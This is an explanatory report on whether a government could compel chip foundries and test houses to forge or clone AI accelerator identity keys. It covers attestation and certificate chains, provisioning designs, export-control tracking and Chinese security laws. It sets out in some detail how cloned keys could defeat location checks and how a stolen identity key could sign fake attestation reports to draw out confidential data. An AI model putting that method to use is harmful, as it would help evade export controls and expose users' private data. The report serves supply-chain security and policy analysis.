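# Can a government force a chip factory to forge AI chip identities? Law, precedent and safeguards

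## How an AI chip gets its identity and what it means to forge one

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known are designed by the American company Nvidia. A modern data-centre GPU acquires a secret key during manufacture, which it can use to prove over a network that it is genuine. Companies rely on that proof before they send confidential data to a rented machine. American export officials are also starting to rely on it to find out where chips sold abroad are.

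Nvidia and most of its rivals do not make their own chips. A foundry makes the silicon to the designer's plans, and an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) packages and tests it. The government of the territory where each plant is located can make demands of the plant without the designer's consent. If the plant handles the chips' secret keys or signs the certificates that go with them, that government may be able to order it to create false identities or copy real ones.

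### Keys, certificates and a successful check

The proof uses a digital signature. A signing key has a private half, which produces signatures, and a matching public half, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. The private half inside a chip is its device identity key. The proof is reliable only if the component that does the signing is the only one with access to its private key. Nvidia states this condition in its documentation for its GB200 switch systems, the networking part of its server racks.

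A signature alone doesn't prove that it came from a real chip, since anyone can make a pair of keys on a laptop. The person checking it also needs a device certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that this particular public key belongs to a real chip. A checker can't know every CA, so a higher CA signs a certificate for the lower one, and so on up to a root CA whose public key the checker already has. Together, these certificates form a certificate chain.

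Suppose a hospital wants to run a model over patient records on a rented H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, in a building its staff have never seen. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the H100's identity check runs by intercepting the functions in Nvidia's software that perform it. The hospital's own software would begin by collecting five certificates. The GPU supplies its device certificate and a certificate for a second key that signs reports. The Nvidia driver on the server supplies the other three, for the CA that provisioned the chip, the chip model and Nvidia's root. The software replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy, because a doctored driver could supply a false one. It then checks each signature up to the root and asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked (cancelled) any of the certificates.

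The software only then asks the GPU for an attestation report, a signed account of the chip's state. The H100's report has 64 entries, each with a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a setting. The software compares the fingerprints with the approved values that Nvidia publishes. If they all match, the hospital can switch the GPU to its ready state and send the records.

An attacker might try to replay an old, genuine report. Nvidia's switch documentation describes a defense in which the checker supplies a fresh random number and the device signs it together with the measurements, so an old report would contain the wrong number.

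The procedure is reliable only if nobody else holds a copy of the device identity key and no CA in the chain has signed a key that is not in a genuine chip. The hospital cannot check either condition remotely. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's mechanism requires trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys and does not show where a machine is physically located.

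### Where in manufacturing the identity goes in

A chip passes through five steps on its way to a data centre, often in several countries:

1. Wafer fabrication. The foundry builds many copies of the chip on a disc of silicon. Each copy is a die.
2. Wafer test. Fine probes touch each die, power it up and pick out the faulty ones.
3. Packaging. A plant cuts up the wafer and mounts the good dies, together with their memory, on a base that connects them to the outside.
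4. Final test. Machines run the packaged chip at speed and sort it by grade.
5. Board assembly. A manufacturer solders the chip to a circuit board, often with separate small security chips, and builds the board into a server.

Fabrication prints the same pattern on every die, so a chip normally can't get its own secret until a machine can power up each die individually. This can happen at wafer test, at final test or, particularly for the separate security chips, at board assembly. In this process, called provisioning, the chip receives or generates its identity key and a CA signs the certificate. The two steps can happen at different stations or even in different countries.

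Whether the plant ever holds a chip's private key depends on how the key is created. A machine on the test floor can generate the key and write it into the chip's fuses, tiny switches that can be set only once. That machine then has a copy of the key, at least briefly. The chip can instead generate its own key and give out only the public half, so the plant never has the private key. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's key goes into fuses "during silicon manufacturing" and that only one security processor on the chip can read it afterwards. That phrase could mean wafer test or final test, and it leaves open who generated the key. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes the other approach, for AI chips designed by the British company Graphcore. Firmware on the device derives the identity keys, and Graphcore is to issue the certificates for them. The firmware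 starts from a hardware secret that must still come from somewhere, so this approach reduces the exposure but may not eliminate it.

A chip that makes its own key still needs a certificate. Someone has to assure the CA that the public key came from an approved chip, and the plant is in a position to know. Nvidia (2026) says that CAs for each manufacturing facility directly sign the device certificates for its switch trays. A buyer may add its own certificate on delivery, and a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, sets out how. But the buyer then relies on the vendor's certificate chain when the chip arrives, perhaps along with other evidence, so it could end up endorsing an identity that was false from the start.

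### What a state might want from the plant

"Forging a chip's identity" can mean several things, and they differ in what the plant has to do and in who gets hurt.

A state might want extra identities that pass verification although the designer never approved a chip for them. These are forged identities in the strict sense. The obvious use is to make unrecorded chips look legitimate, such as dies that the plant reported as scrap or made beyond the designer's order. With a proper key and certificate, these chips pass everywhere as regular stock, and they appear in no export records. A counterfeit could carry such an identity too, though a buyer would probably soon notice if the chip was slow. A key can be written to a chip's fuses only once, so the false identity has to be added during manufacture. A smuggler can put a new sticker on a GPU that has already shipped, but can't easily change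 its key.

Or a state might want clones, which are other devices holding a copy of a real chip's key. Clones defeat location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method, drawing on Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". But the check locates the key rather than the chip, so a cheap device with the same key can sit in the approved data centre and answer on time while the real GPU works in another country.

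Smugglers may already have tried a physical version of this forgery. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a case that American prosecutors filed in March 2026 about an intermediary that bought roughly $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors allege that the scheme used replica servers to deceive inspectors, though no court has found this to be true. A cloned key would let such a replica fool a cryptographic check too.

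Someone who holds a chip's private keys can impersonate a trusted machine without a second chip. In the hospital's case, the H100's identity key signs the certificate for the key that signs reports. Whoever has the identity key can therefore certify a reporting key of their own, fill a report with the approved values that Nvidia publishes, and sign it. The hospital's software would accept the report as proof of a sound GPU and send the patient records to a program under the state's control. The state would still have to route the hospital's traffic to that program, which is easiest if it also controls the data centre. A CA's private key is more powerful still, since its holder can forge identities at any time and far from the factory.

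The last operation is falsifying factory records, which does not itself give any chip a valid identity. Auditors compare scrap counts, test logs and lists of issued certificates to see whether a plant has signed for more chips than it shipped. A state would want these records falsified to hide one of the other operations, or to remove good chips from the count by recording them as rejects.

### Why the question has become pressing

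Until recently, a forged identity would mainly have harmed customers of confidential computing, like the hospital. Two developments are giving identities a second use, in export control.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States, the "neoclouds" that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia told CBS News that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company will also check customers' sites after delivery (*Nvidia expands chip export controls and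 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Earlier in November, Nvidia had required enrolment only from cloud firms in Southeast Asia that wanted its official partner status, and enrolment was otherwise voluntary, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Fleet Intelligence is a program that runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. When Nvidia (2026) announced the program's general release in May, it said that the program uses the company's attestation software and that its source code is open. *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, on the Russian trade site ServerNews, adds that the tool validates firmware using Nvidia's root certificates. The identity check can therefore be no more reliable than the certificate chain it depends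 on, and a forged identity that passed the hospital's check would presumably also pass an export audit.

It is unclear how far the tool can be relied on in practice. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool's cryptographic attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That excludes the older Hopper generation, even though Hopper's H100 can attest. The same article notes that Nvidia has given no start date and has not said exactly how audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not published penalties for providers that fail to comply.

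Congress may soon turn this company policy into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them. The original bill allowed 180 days.

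The definition is loose enough to cover software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, reads the Act as letting Commerce choose among these options, so Commerce could apply it without relying on chip identities. Nvidia's choice of tool makes that less likely, because a working identity check already exists.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said that his was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders and that the text had changed little. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century.

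### Four kinds of order, and the order to lie

A government can make four kinds of legal demand on a chip factory, and the power to make one does not imply the power to make the others.

| Order | What the plant must do | What it might mean at a test house |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hand over what already exists | Copies of stored keys, test logs, lists of certificates |
| Access | Let officials into premises or systems | An official connects to the machine that provisions chips |
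| Requisition | Give up control of property | The state runs the line and its signing equipment itself |
| Assistance | Do something new for the state | Engineers add a step that copies keys, or sign extra certificates |

A disclosure order won't produce any keys if the plant doesn't keep them. Access to the plant may still let an official copy keys if they pass through its machines in readable form. Requisition gives the government the equipment, but perhaps not the passwords or the chip designer's cooperation, and the designer is likely to notice the takeover. The most direct way to get extra identities is through assistance from staff who know the system.

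It also matters whether the law allows an order to require a falsehood. A plant that knowingly signs a device certificate for an unapproved chip makes a false statement to everyone who checks it, and altering the scrap count is also a false statement. Handing over stored keys is different, because the keys are real and the existing certificates were true when the CA signed them. The plant might have to lie later, if the designer's auditor asks whether anyone has copied the keys. A law that binds the plant to secrecy may let it decline to answer. Whether the law can make it answer "no" is a separate question, which a statute can leave open even if it gives the state broad power to demand technical help and imposes strict secrecy.

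A government can coerce a plant without citing a law, for example by threatening its licences or detaining a manager. The distinction between forcing a plant to stay silent and forcing it to lie then gives the plant very little protection.

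## What each manufacturing site could be ordered to produce

A government order can obtain from a plant only what the staff there hold or can make. To judge how exposed a chip is, a buyer needs a list of the sites that handled it, what each one held, and which governments had power over the people working there. The list goes out of date quickly because test houses change owners and open plants in new countries.

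### From the foundry to the server

Most advanced AI chips are fabricated in Taiwan by TSMC, the foundry that manufactures for Nvidia, AMD and most of their rivals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists TSMC, Nvidia and the toolmaker ASML among the few companies that dominate the AI hardware supply chain, and describes this concentration as an opportunity for regulators. It also gives a single government, Taiwan's, authority over the plants that fabricate nearly every leading accelerator.

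TSMC also does much of the packaging, since these chips need an advanced process. Its Arizona plant now makes Nvidia wafers too, but they may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

A foundry has the chip's full layout and knows how many wafers it has started, but it doesn't normally have device keys. A government that took over a foundry could get more dies than the designer ordered, but they would have no identities until someone later in the supply chain added them.

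That makes the test houses the more sensitive sites, and they are more scattered. In past annual reports, Nvidia has named Taiwan's ASE and SPIL (now one group), the American company Amkor, and Taiwan's KYEC (King Yuan Electronics) among the subcontractors that assemble and test its products. In April 2024, KYEC announced that it would sell its entire 92.16% stake in a subsidiary in Suzhou, China, for 4.9 billion yuan, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to the South China Morning Post, the buyers included an investment fund of the Suzhou Industrial Park, a fund for Shanghai's state-owned enterprises, and TongFu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging and test company.

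KYEC kept its base in Taiwan, where it has a factory in Jhunan, Miaoli County (Wang, 2024, *King Yuan plans to divest its Chinese subsidiary*). Tom's Hardware expected the sale of the Chinese subsidiary to free money for the Taiwanese plants and for work on AI chips (*Top semiconductor company leaves China due to U.S. sanctions, cut-throat competition*). On 22 May 2026, KYEC opened a test plant in Ang Mo Kio, Singapore, with wafer test equipment (KYEC, 2026). A list of KYEC's plants from the start of 2024 would now wrongly include Suzhou and omit Singapore.

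When a plant is sold, the buyer also gets any keys or logs kept from earlier production, unless the seller wipes them first. Whether the Suzhou plant ever handled identity keys is unknown.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, used to own assembly and test plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia. AMD (2015) announced that it would put both, with about 1,700 employees and their managers, into a joint venture controlled by a Chinese company, Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, which would own 85%. The deal closed in April 2016 for $371 million and left AMD with 15% (Rockwell, 2016, *AMD sells majority stake in Asian assembly, testing operations*). Nantong Fujitsu is now called TongFu, the company that bought into KYEC's Suzhou plant eight years later.

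The Penang operation has since grown. InvestPenang's *TF-AMD Expands its Presence in Malaysia with New Manufacturing Site* describes an additional 1.5-million-square-foot building, due in 2023, that would bring the venture's total to more than 2.3 million square feet. AMD's finance chief at the time still called it "our joint venture". Liang's October 2025 article, *Tongfu Microelectronics taps AMD synergy to command the AI packaging frontier*, also gives the 85% figure. AMD held 15% at closing, but its share may have changed.

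TongFu said in an interview that it was AMD's largest packaging and testing supplier and that its services covered AI accelerators, according to SemiMedia's *Tongfu becomes AMD's largest packaging and testing supplier* (2024). In April 2026, DIGITIMES's *Tongfu Microelectronics profit jumps on AI chip packaging, AMD demand* still described AMD as a key customer. Neither article names the plant that handles the accelerators. That is a serious gap for anyone judging a chip's identity, because the Suzhou and Penang plants are under different governments.

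The last step is board assembly, where the separate security chips may get their identities. Much of this work happens in Asia, though Nvidia is adding production in the United States and Latin America.

### How a government reaches the people in a plant

The government of the territory where a plant stands has the most direct power over it, because it can send in officials and issue all four kinds of order, as far as its law allows. Foreign ownership changes little when officials arrive. While KYEC owned the Suzhou plant, it could not have kept Chinese officials out.

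A government can also work through a plant's owner. China can't send police into a plant in Penang, but it can summon the directors of the plant's controlling shareholder, which is a Chinese company. Those directors could instruct the managers in Penang, replace those who refuse, or copy data from any computer systems that parent and subsidiary share. The managers would still have to obey Malaysian law, which might forbid what the owner asks. This route is much weaker when the parent has no technical access of its own, because getting a key that exists only in a machine in Penang would then require the cooperation of somebody there.

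A government may also be able to pressure its citizens who work at chip factories abroad. An engineer may have family at home, plan to return, or have legal duties there as a citizen, and the employer may never learn of the pressure. But the government gains only what that engineer can do alone, so a test floor is far more exposed if one engineer can change the provisioning software than if a colleague must approve each change.

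A government can also use its leverage over the parent firm's other business, even if that business has no connection with the plant. Game Industry Library (2026), a trade site, describes a warning in Nvidia's annual report that the company could face fines and business restrictions in China. Chinese antitrust regulators had reached preliminary findings against it over how it complied with American export controls. That dispute doesn't concern chip identities, but a regulator with an open case against a company could offer leniency in exchange for a favor, without putting the request in writing.

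More than one government applies this kind of pressure. When KYEC left China, it blamed geopolitics in a statement quoted by Silicon UK, giving "United States' restrictions on China's semiconductor industry technology" as an example. Wang reports that stiffer competition in the Chinese market also played a part. American policy was probably only one cause, but it helped move a plant in China to new owners who were more exposed to pressure from Beijing than KYEC had been.

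More than one government can have power over the same plant. Malaysia can reach the Penang plant because it is on Malaysian territory, China can reach it through the majority owner, and the United States has some influence through AMD, which is both a shareholder and a customer. Singapore can reach KYEC's Singapore plant because it is on Singaporean territory, and Taiwan can reach it through the parent company. A buyer who records only the country printed on the package will miss the governments that have power through a plant's owners or customers, and the chip may have received its key in a different country.

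### What an order yields under different provisioning designs

If a government secretly controlled a test house for three months, what it had at the end would depend on two choices the chip's designer had already made: where the identity key comes from and who signs the certificate.

If a machine on the test floor creates the keys, the government can copy every key created from 1 March, when the order arrives, and use the copies to make clones. Chips tested in February are safe only if the plant erased its copies of their keys. Deletion therefore protects only chips made before the order. A designer can reduce the risk by creating the keys elsewhere and sending them in encrypted form to a sealed module, which writes them directly into the chips. A disclosure order to the plant would then produce only unreadable files. But the government of the place where the designer creates the keys could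 order that site to hand them over.

If each chip generates its own key, three months of complete access would give the government the public keys, the certificates and the test logs, none of which would let it impersonate a chip. It could make clones only if the test equipment can read the chip's secrets. Chips are most exposed during testing, because engineers need to see inside them to find faults. The designer has to show that the secret stays hidden even then, and the plant's own assurances mean little if it is under government orders.

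Neither way of making keys determines who can create a new identity. If a CA operates inside the plant, the staff can have it certify a key that is not in a genuine chip. Designers usually keep the CA's key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and is built never to release the key. Officials who copied the plant's disks would therefore get nothing useful, but they could collect forged identities from 1 March to 31 May by making the operators keep working. These identities would pass checks until the designer discovered them and revoked their certificates. If the CA's key were instead stored in an ordinary file, the officials could copy it and keep forging identities after losing the plant on 31 May.

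The designer can also keep the CA in another country and have the plant send it requests. A compelled plant can still submit a request for a key that isn't in a genuine chip, because the CA can't inspect the chip. But each request leaves a record abroad that the plant's government can't alter, and the CA can refuse to sign once requests exceed the number of good dies the foundry shipped. This limits the forged identities to as many as fit within the numbers the plant reports. The government of the country where the CA operates could also order the CA to sign forged identities.

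The safest combination for a buyer is a chip that generates its own key and a certificate authority (CA) in another country, because a compelled plant could then produce only a limited number of forged identities and no clones. If keys are injected and the CA is on the premises, the plant could produce any number of forged identities and clones. For most chips, the designer hasn't published enough to show which arrangement it uses.

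### What Nvidia publishes about its own signing

Nvidia gives its most specific public account for a part that isn't a GPU: the switch trays in its server racks. Each tray contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds a key for signing reports about the tray. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* sets out the certificate chain above that key:

- Nvidia's root CA signs its own certificate, and an internal Nvidia service manages its key.
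- An intermediate CA for TPM identities comes next. Nvidia stores its key at headquarters.
- Below it are the "provisioning facility" CAs. Each one "directly certifies and provisions" the device identities, and several exist for each manufacturing facility.
- The TPM's own signing key is at the bottom.

Because the intermediate key stays at headquarters, a government that controlled a facility CA could forge identities for switch trays but couldn't create more CAs. Nvidia could revoke the compromised CA and sign a replacement. Having several CAs per facility may also limit the damage, since Nvidia could revoke one without invalidating everything made there.

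Nvidia says where the intermediate key is kept but not where the facility CAs run. They could be machines on the factory floor, or Nvidia could run them elsewhere on each factory's behalf. The factory floor seems more likely, because the CAs provision the devices as well as certify them. If they are there, an assistance order to the factory could produce forged tray identities until someone noticed. If they are elsewhere, the factory can only send them requests.

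The TPM comes from another company, which certifies a second key inside the module. This key can decrypt messages but can't sign them, and a checker can use it to confirm that the TPM is real. If the checker does this, a government that controlled only the tray factory would need a supply of genuine TPMs. The TPM manufacturer's plant, wherever it is, therefore belongs on the buyer's list too.

Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists four more kinds of component in a tray that sign reports about their own firmware, each with a separate security chip called an external root of trust. Forging the evidence for a complete tray would therefore take several identities, which might come from different plants. The external roots of trust accept only certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root, according to Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, but the company's network cards have spare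 slots where a customer can add its own certificate chain (Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*). On those cards, the three upper certificates are part of the software image, and the device's own certificate is stored in write-protected memory during manufacture. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same arrangement for the next generation.

Anyone can see some of these CAs by name on the public web service where Nvidia publishes its certificates for download. The service lists the CAs for switch trays in Nvidia's newer VR NVL racks. Four CAs under one intermediate CA are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The gaps may mean that others exist, or the numbers may follow some internal scheme. The names don't include locations, so a customer can tell when different CAs signed two trays, but not, from the names, whether one tray came from Mexico and the other from Taiwan.

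Less public information is available about GPUs. Nertney (2023) writes in the white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that Nvidia keeps the public half of each chip's identity key, while "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process". If there were copies to destroy, the private key probably existed outside the chip for a time, which suggests that it was injected. Nertney doesn't say where the copies were or who destroyed them. In the test house example, destroying the copies would protect the chips tested in February but none of those tested in March.

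Nertney also explains that a checker can fetch the device certificate from the GPU or from Nvidia's online identity service, using an identifier embedded in the chip. Since Nvidia keeps the public keys, it could in principle sign the certificates far from the production line, but it may not do so. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the CA directly above the H100's device certificate is called the "Provisioner" CA. Its name resembles that of the facility CAs for switch trays, which occupy the same position in the chain. This suggests that H100 certificates come from a factory, but doesn't show it.

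Nvidia publishes few specifications, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together much of their account. They found that Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations differ on which GPU processor produces the attestation report. Intel (2026) documents how its verification service checks both Hopper GPUs and the newer Blackwell ones, but a customer can check a Blackwell GPU without learning how it got its key. Until Nvidia publishes more, a cautious buyer should assume that a plant handled the H100's private key and that a CA at or near the plant signed its certificate.

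### Caliptra's guidance on signing

Caliptra is an open design for a security block that chip companies can build into their processors. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts it, has published guidance on how to provision it, so outsiders can examine the kind of procedure that Nvidia mostly keeps private.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a new chip moves through a series of states recorded in its fuses, with no way back to an earlier state. Testers first unlock the chip to look for faults. They then move it into a manufacturing state and program the remaining fuses, including those that hold a secret seed from which the chip derives its identity key. The chip produces a signing request containing the public half of the key, with a check value computed from a secret. The test machine passes the request to an HSM, which verifies the check value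 and signs the certificate. Finally, the testers lock the chip into its production state.

The check value limits what a government could gain by compelling a plant. An HSM that signs whatever it receives would certify a key generated on a laptop, but this one rejects any request without a valid check value. The protection lasts as long as the plant doesn't know the secret behind the value. A buyer should also ask whether the seed ever exists outside the chip. CHIPS Alliance describes a programming sequence that runs through the Caliptra core, which is better than having a tester supply the value, but the chip's builders decide how to implement it.

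CHIPS Alliance recommends that an "external CA", protected by an HSM "on an isolated manufacturing network", sign the request. "External" means outside the chip. The CA may well be in the same building as the test machine, and an isolated network makes that more likely, though a company could run a private link to another country. Isolation protects well against hackers but does little against a government that can enter the building. In that respect, the guidance probably leaves a chip about as exposed as a switch tray whose facility CA is on the factory floor. The check on each request is an additional safeguard, and Nvidia's public description of the trays doesn't mention an equivalent.

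The foundry does hold a secret in this design, the password that first opens a blank chip for testing. Most of the passwords that move a chip from one state to the next go into its fuses, but this one is a constant in the circuit design, so anyone with the complete design could in principle recover it. It gives access only to chips that have not yet received any secrets, so its loss would help someone work on diverted dies without exposing a finished chip.

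Caliptra also has a scrap state, in which the chip erases the secrets in its fuses. Any chip can enter it at any point, without a password. If a plant put its rejects into that state, nobody could bring them back as working chips with their old identities. But a plant under orders might record the step without performing it.

This guidance is voluntary. CHIPS Alliance states that a company can use the Caliptra trademark without following it, and that it does not cover securing the provisioning equipment. The steps are written as if they all took place at final test, but a company can choose another stage. A chip containing Caliptra could therefore have had its certificate signed almost anywhere, and buyers would have to ask the designer where.

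### One accelerator, site by site

In a hypothetical case, an American company designs an accelerator. A Taiwanese foundry makes and tests the wafers and packages the chips. Final testing takes place at a Penang plant with a Chinese majority owner. There, each chip generates its own key, and a facility CA whose key is stored in an HSM signs the chip's certificate. A Taiwanese manufacturer assembles the boards in Mexico and adds a TPM to each one. A second facility CA issues the TPM's certificate. The designer keeps the upper CAs in the United States.

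The table gives the worst result at each site if the staff cooperate fully with the government and the designer doesn't notice. If the designer had chosen to inject keys at final test, the Penang plant could also clone every chip that passed through while the order was in force.

| Step | Place | What the site holds | Who can give orders or apply pressure | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Taiwan | Full chip layout, wafer counts | Taiwan, through territory and owner | Unrecorded blank dies |
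| Wafer test | Taiwan | Passwords for testing, lists of good and bad dies | Taiwan, through territory and owner; employees' home states | Good dies recorded as scrap and diverted |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Unfinished chips, counts of finished ones | Taiwan, through territory and owner | Unrecorded chips that work but have no identity |
| Final test | Penang, Malaysia | Facility CA, public keys, certificate records | Malaysia, through territory; China, through the owner; employees' home states | Forged identities in any number until revocation |
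| Board assembly | Mexico | TPMs and a separate facility CA for boards | Mexico, through territory; Taiwan, through the owner; employees' home states | Forged board identities, with the accelerator's own identity unaffected |
| Upper CAs | United States | Root and intermediate CA keys | United States, through territory and owner | New CAs that can certify any device |

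## What Chinese law can require of a factory or test house

The Chinese government has power over test houses in China, such as the Suzhou plants that Chinese buyers took over from KYEC and AMD, and over Chinese companies that own plants abroad, such as the one in Penang. Its intelligence officers may by law enter a plant, take what they find and demand help from the staff. The statute they would most likely cite doesn't mention false certificates or copied keys, and lawyers disagree about whether its general wording would let officers order either one.

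### The National Intelligence Law

Most of the disagreement is about the National Intelligence Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed in June 2017. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025) describes it as China's first public regulation of intelligence work. The current text is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2018). JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March, lists no later amendment. The law gives powers to the state security organs, police intelligence and military intelligence, so an officer from any of them could visit a test house.

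Article 16 lets an officer with approval and identification enter restricted premises, question staff, and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items", as translated in the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. Those words clearly cover a file of stored device keys and, as an item, an HSM, though an officer who took the HSM still wouldn't have the key inside it. The article leaves other state rules to determine who approves the visit, and it doesn't mention a court.

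Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and set up their own workplaces and equipment if they need to. They must return requisitioned property promptly, pay for its use and compensate the owner for losses. Production machinery isn't listed, so on a strict reading officers could take over the test floor as a site and install their own computer beside the line, but they couldn't requisition the provisioning machine itself. In practice, this limit might make little difference to the staff once officers controlled the room.

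Article 14 lets the agencies "request relevant organs, organisations, and citizens provide necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean anything from a request to a demand. The translation matters less because Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep its secrets. Neither article limits this help to handing over things that already exist.

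The law also limits the agencies. Article 8 requires them to act according to law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 31 makes violations punishable. Help must be "necessary" under Article 14, but the statute names no independent body to decide whether it is.

Under Articles 28 and 29, someone who obstructs officers in lawful intelligence work, or leaks state secrets connected with intelligence work, may face discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days in detention, and prosecution if the act is a crime. The law has no separate penalty for declining to help, and it isn't clear that a polite refusal counts as obstruction. But the state security organs can impose the detention, and they may also have made the demand.

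### Duties in other security laws

The National Security Law of 2015 contains a similar duty in Article 77. According to WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, organisations must give state security agencies "necessary support and assistance" and keep any state secrets they learn confidential. WireScreen regards the law as a policy framework and finds such open-ended terms unsurprising. The law's purposes also extend beyond intelligence, and Article 1 in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) includes the smooth progress of reform and modernisation. An official who wanted advanced chips for Chinese AI companies could fit that aim under this law more easily than under one about intelligence.

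The Cybersecurity Law has language closer to a test engineer's job. It requires network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to the offices that protect national security, according to CNAS (2019), an American think tank. This provision was numbered Article 28 until the latest amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. A telecoms company is plainly a network operator, but it is less clear whether a test house that runs its own factory network is one. The police are among the departments that supervise compliance, according to a translation of the amended law by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

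The Counter-Terrorism Law also requires technical assistance, but an officer would have to connect chip identities with terrorism to use it. The National Defense Mobilization Law covers requisition and would matter mainly in a war or near-war crisis, most obviously a conflict over Taiwan. Foreign designers would probably stop trusting mainland plants at that point anyway.

The Cryptography Law seems to give the plant some protection, because it limits officials' power to demand source code, the human-readable text of a program. SIIS (2021), a research institute in Shanghai, accused the US government of misreading this law and others with "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions". Even on the institute's reading, the limit would do little to protect a chip's identity, because device keys and signatures aren't source code. At most, it might protect the software that runs the provisioning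 machine.

The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is mainly about catching spies rather than making firms help. But Backer (2023) points out that, under Article 70, its provisions also apply when state security organs act against other threats to national security. Officers could therefore use its powers at a plant where nobody suspects espionage. According to Mondaq, the revision also widened their power to punish. The law's definition of espionage strongly affects what staff can safely tell a foreign customer, for example during an audit.

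A plant might also pass on valuable information without receiving any order. ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a US intelligence notice, describes a 2021 Chinese rule that requires companies with operations in China to report security flaws they find in their systems or software. They may not share a flaw abroad until the authorities have assessed it. If engineers in Suzhou discovered that their test equipment could read a chip's secret fuses, and the rule covered that flaw, the Chinese authorities would learn of it before the American designer did. However, a flaw in a customer's chip may fall outside the rule, and ODNI warns that its notice should not be treated as legal analysis.

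### The 2026 rules on supply chains and foreign sanctions

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 834, on the security of industrial and supply chains, on 31 March 2026, and it took effect when the government published it a week later. The order gives officials broad discretion to open investigations and request information from companies, according to White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations*. The law firm suggests that clients prepare for dawn raids. For integrated circuits, the rules direct authorities to list key areas and build up reserves of goods and production capacity (Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security*). These provisions don't give officials the power to order false certificates, but they do give them a new reason to enter a chip plant and ask for its records.

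The rules may matter more to a designer that wants to stop using a Chinese supplier. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) warns that they cover ordinary commercial conduct that officials think affects the stability of supply, and White & Case lists ending supply relationships with Chinese firms among the likely subjects of inquiry. If an American designer stopped sending chips to a Suzhou test house because it suspected the test house of forging identities, the designer's own Chinese business could now be investigated.

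On the same day, the State Council published regulations against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Article 8 allows officials to ban imports from companies that don't comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026). An older statute, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, already conflicted with American guidance on the Ascend AI chips made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* describes how a company operating in China, including a foreign-owned one, could breach Article 12 of the statute by following that guidance.

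Courts apply these rules. Geopolitechs describes a European company that cited American sanctions when it withheld nearly ¥100 million from a Chinese supplier. The supplier sued in China, and the company had to get a US Treasury licence and pay. A test house that gave American officials records to help trace smuggled chips might face a similar claim, since the law doesn't specify how much help counts as assisting foreign sanctions. Managers could therefore have legal reasons to withhold records that would expose a forgery.

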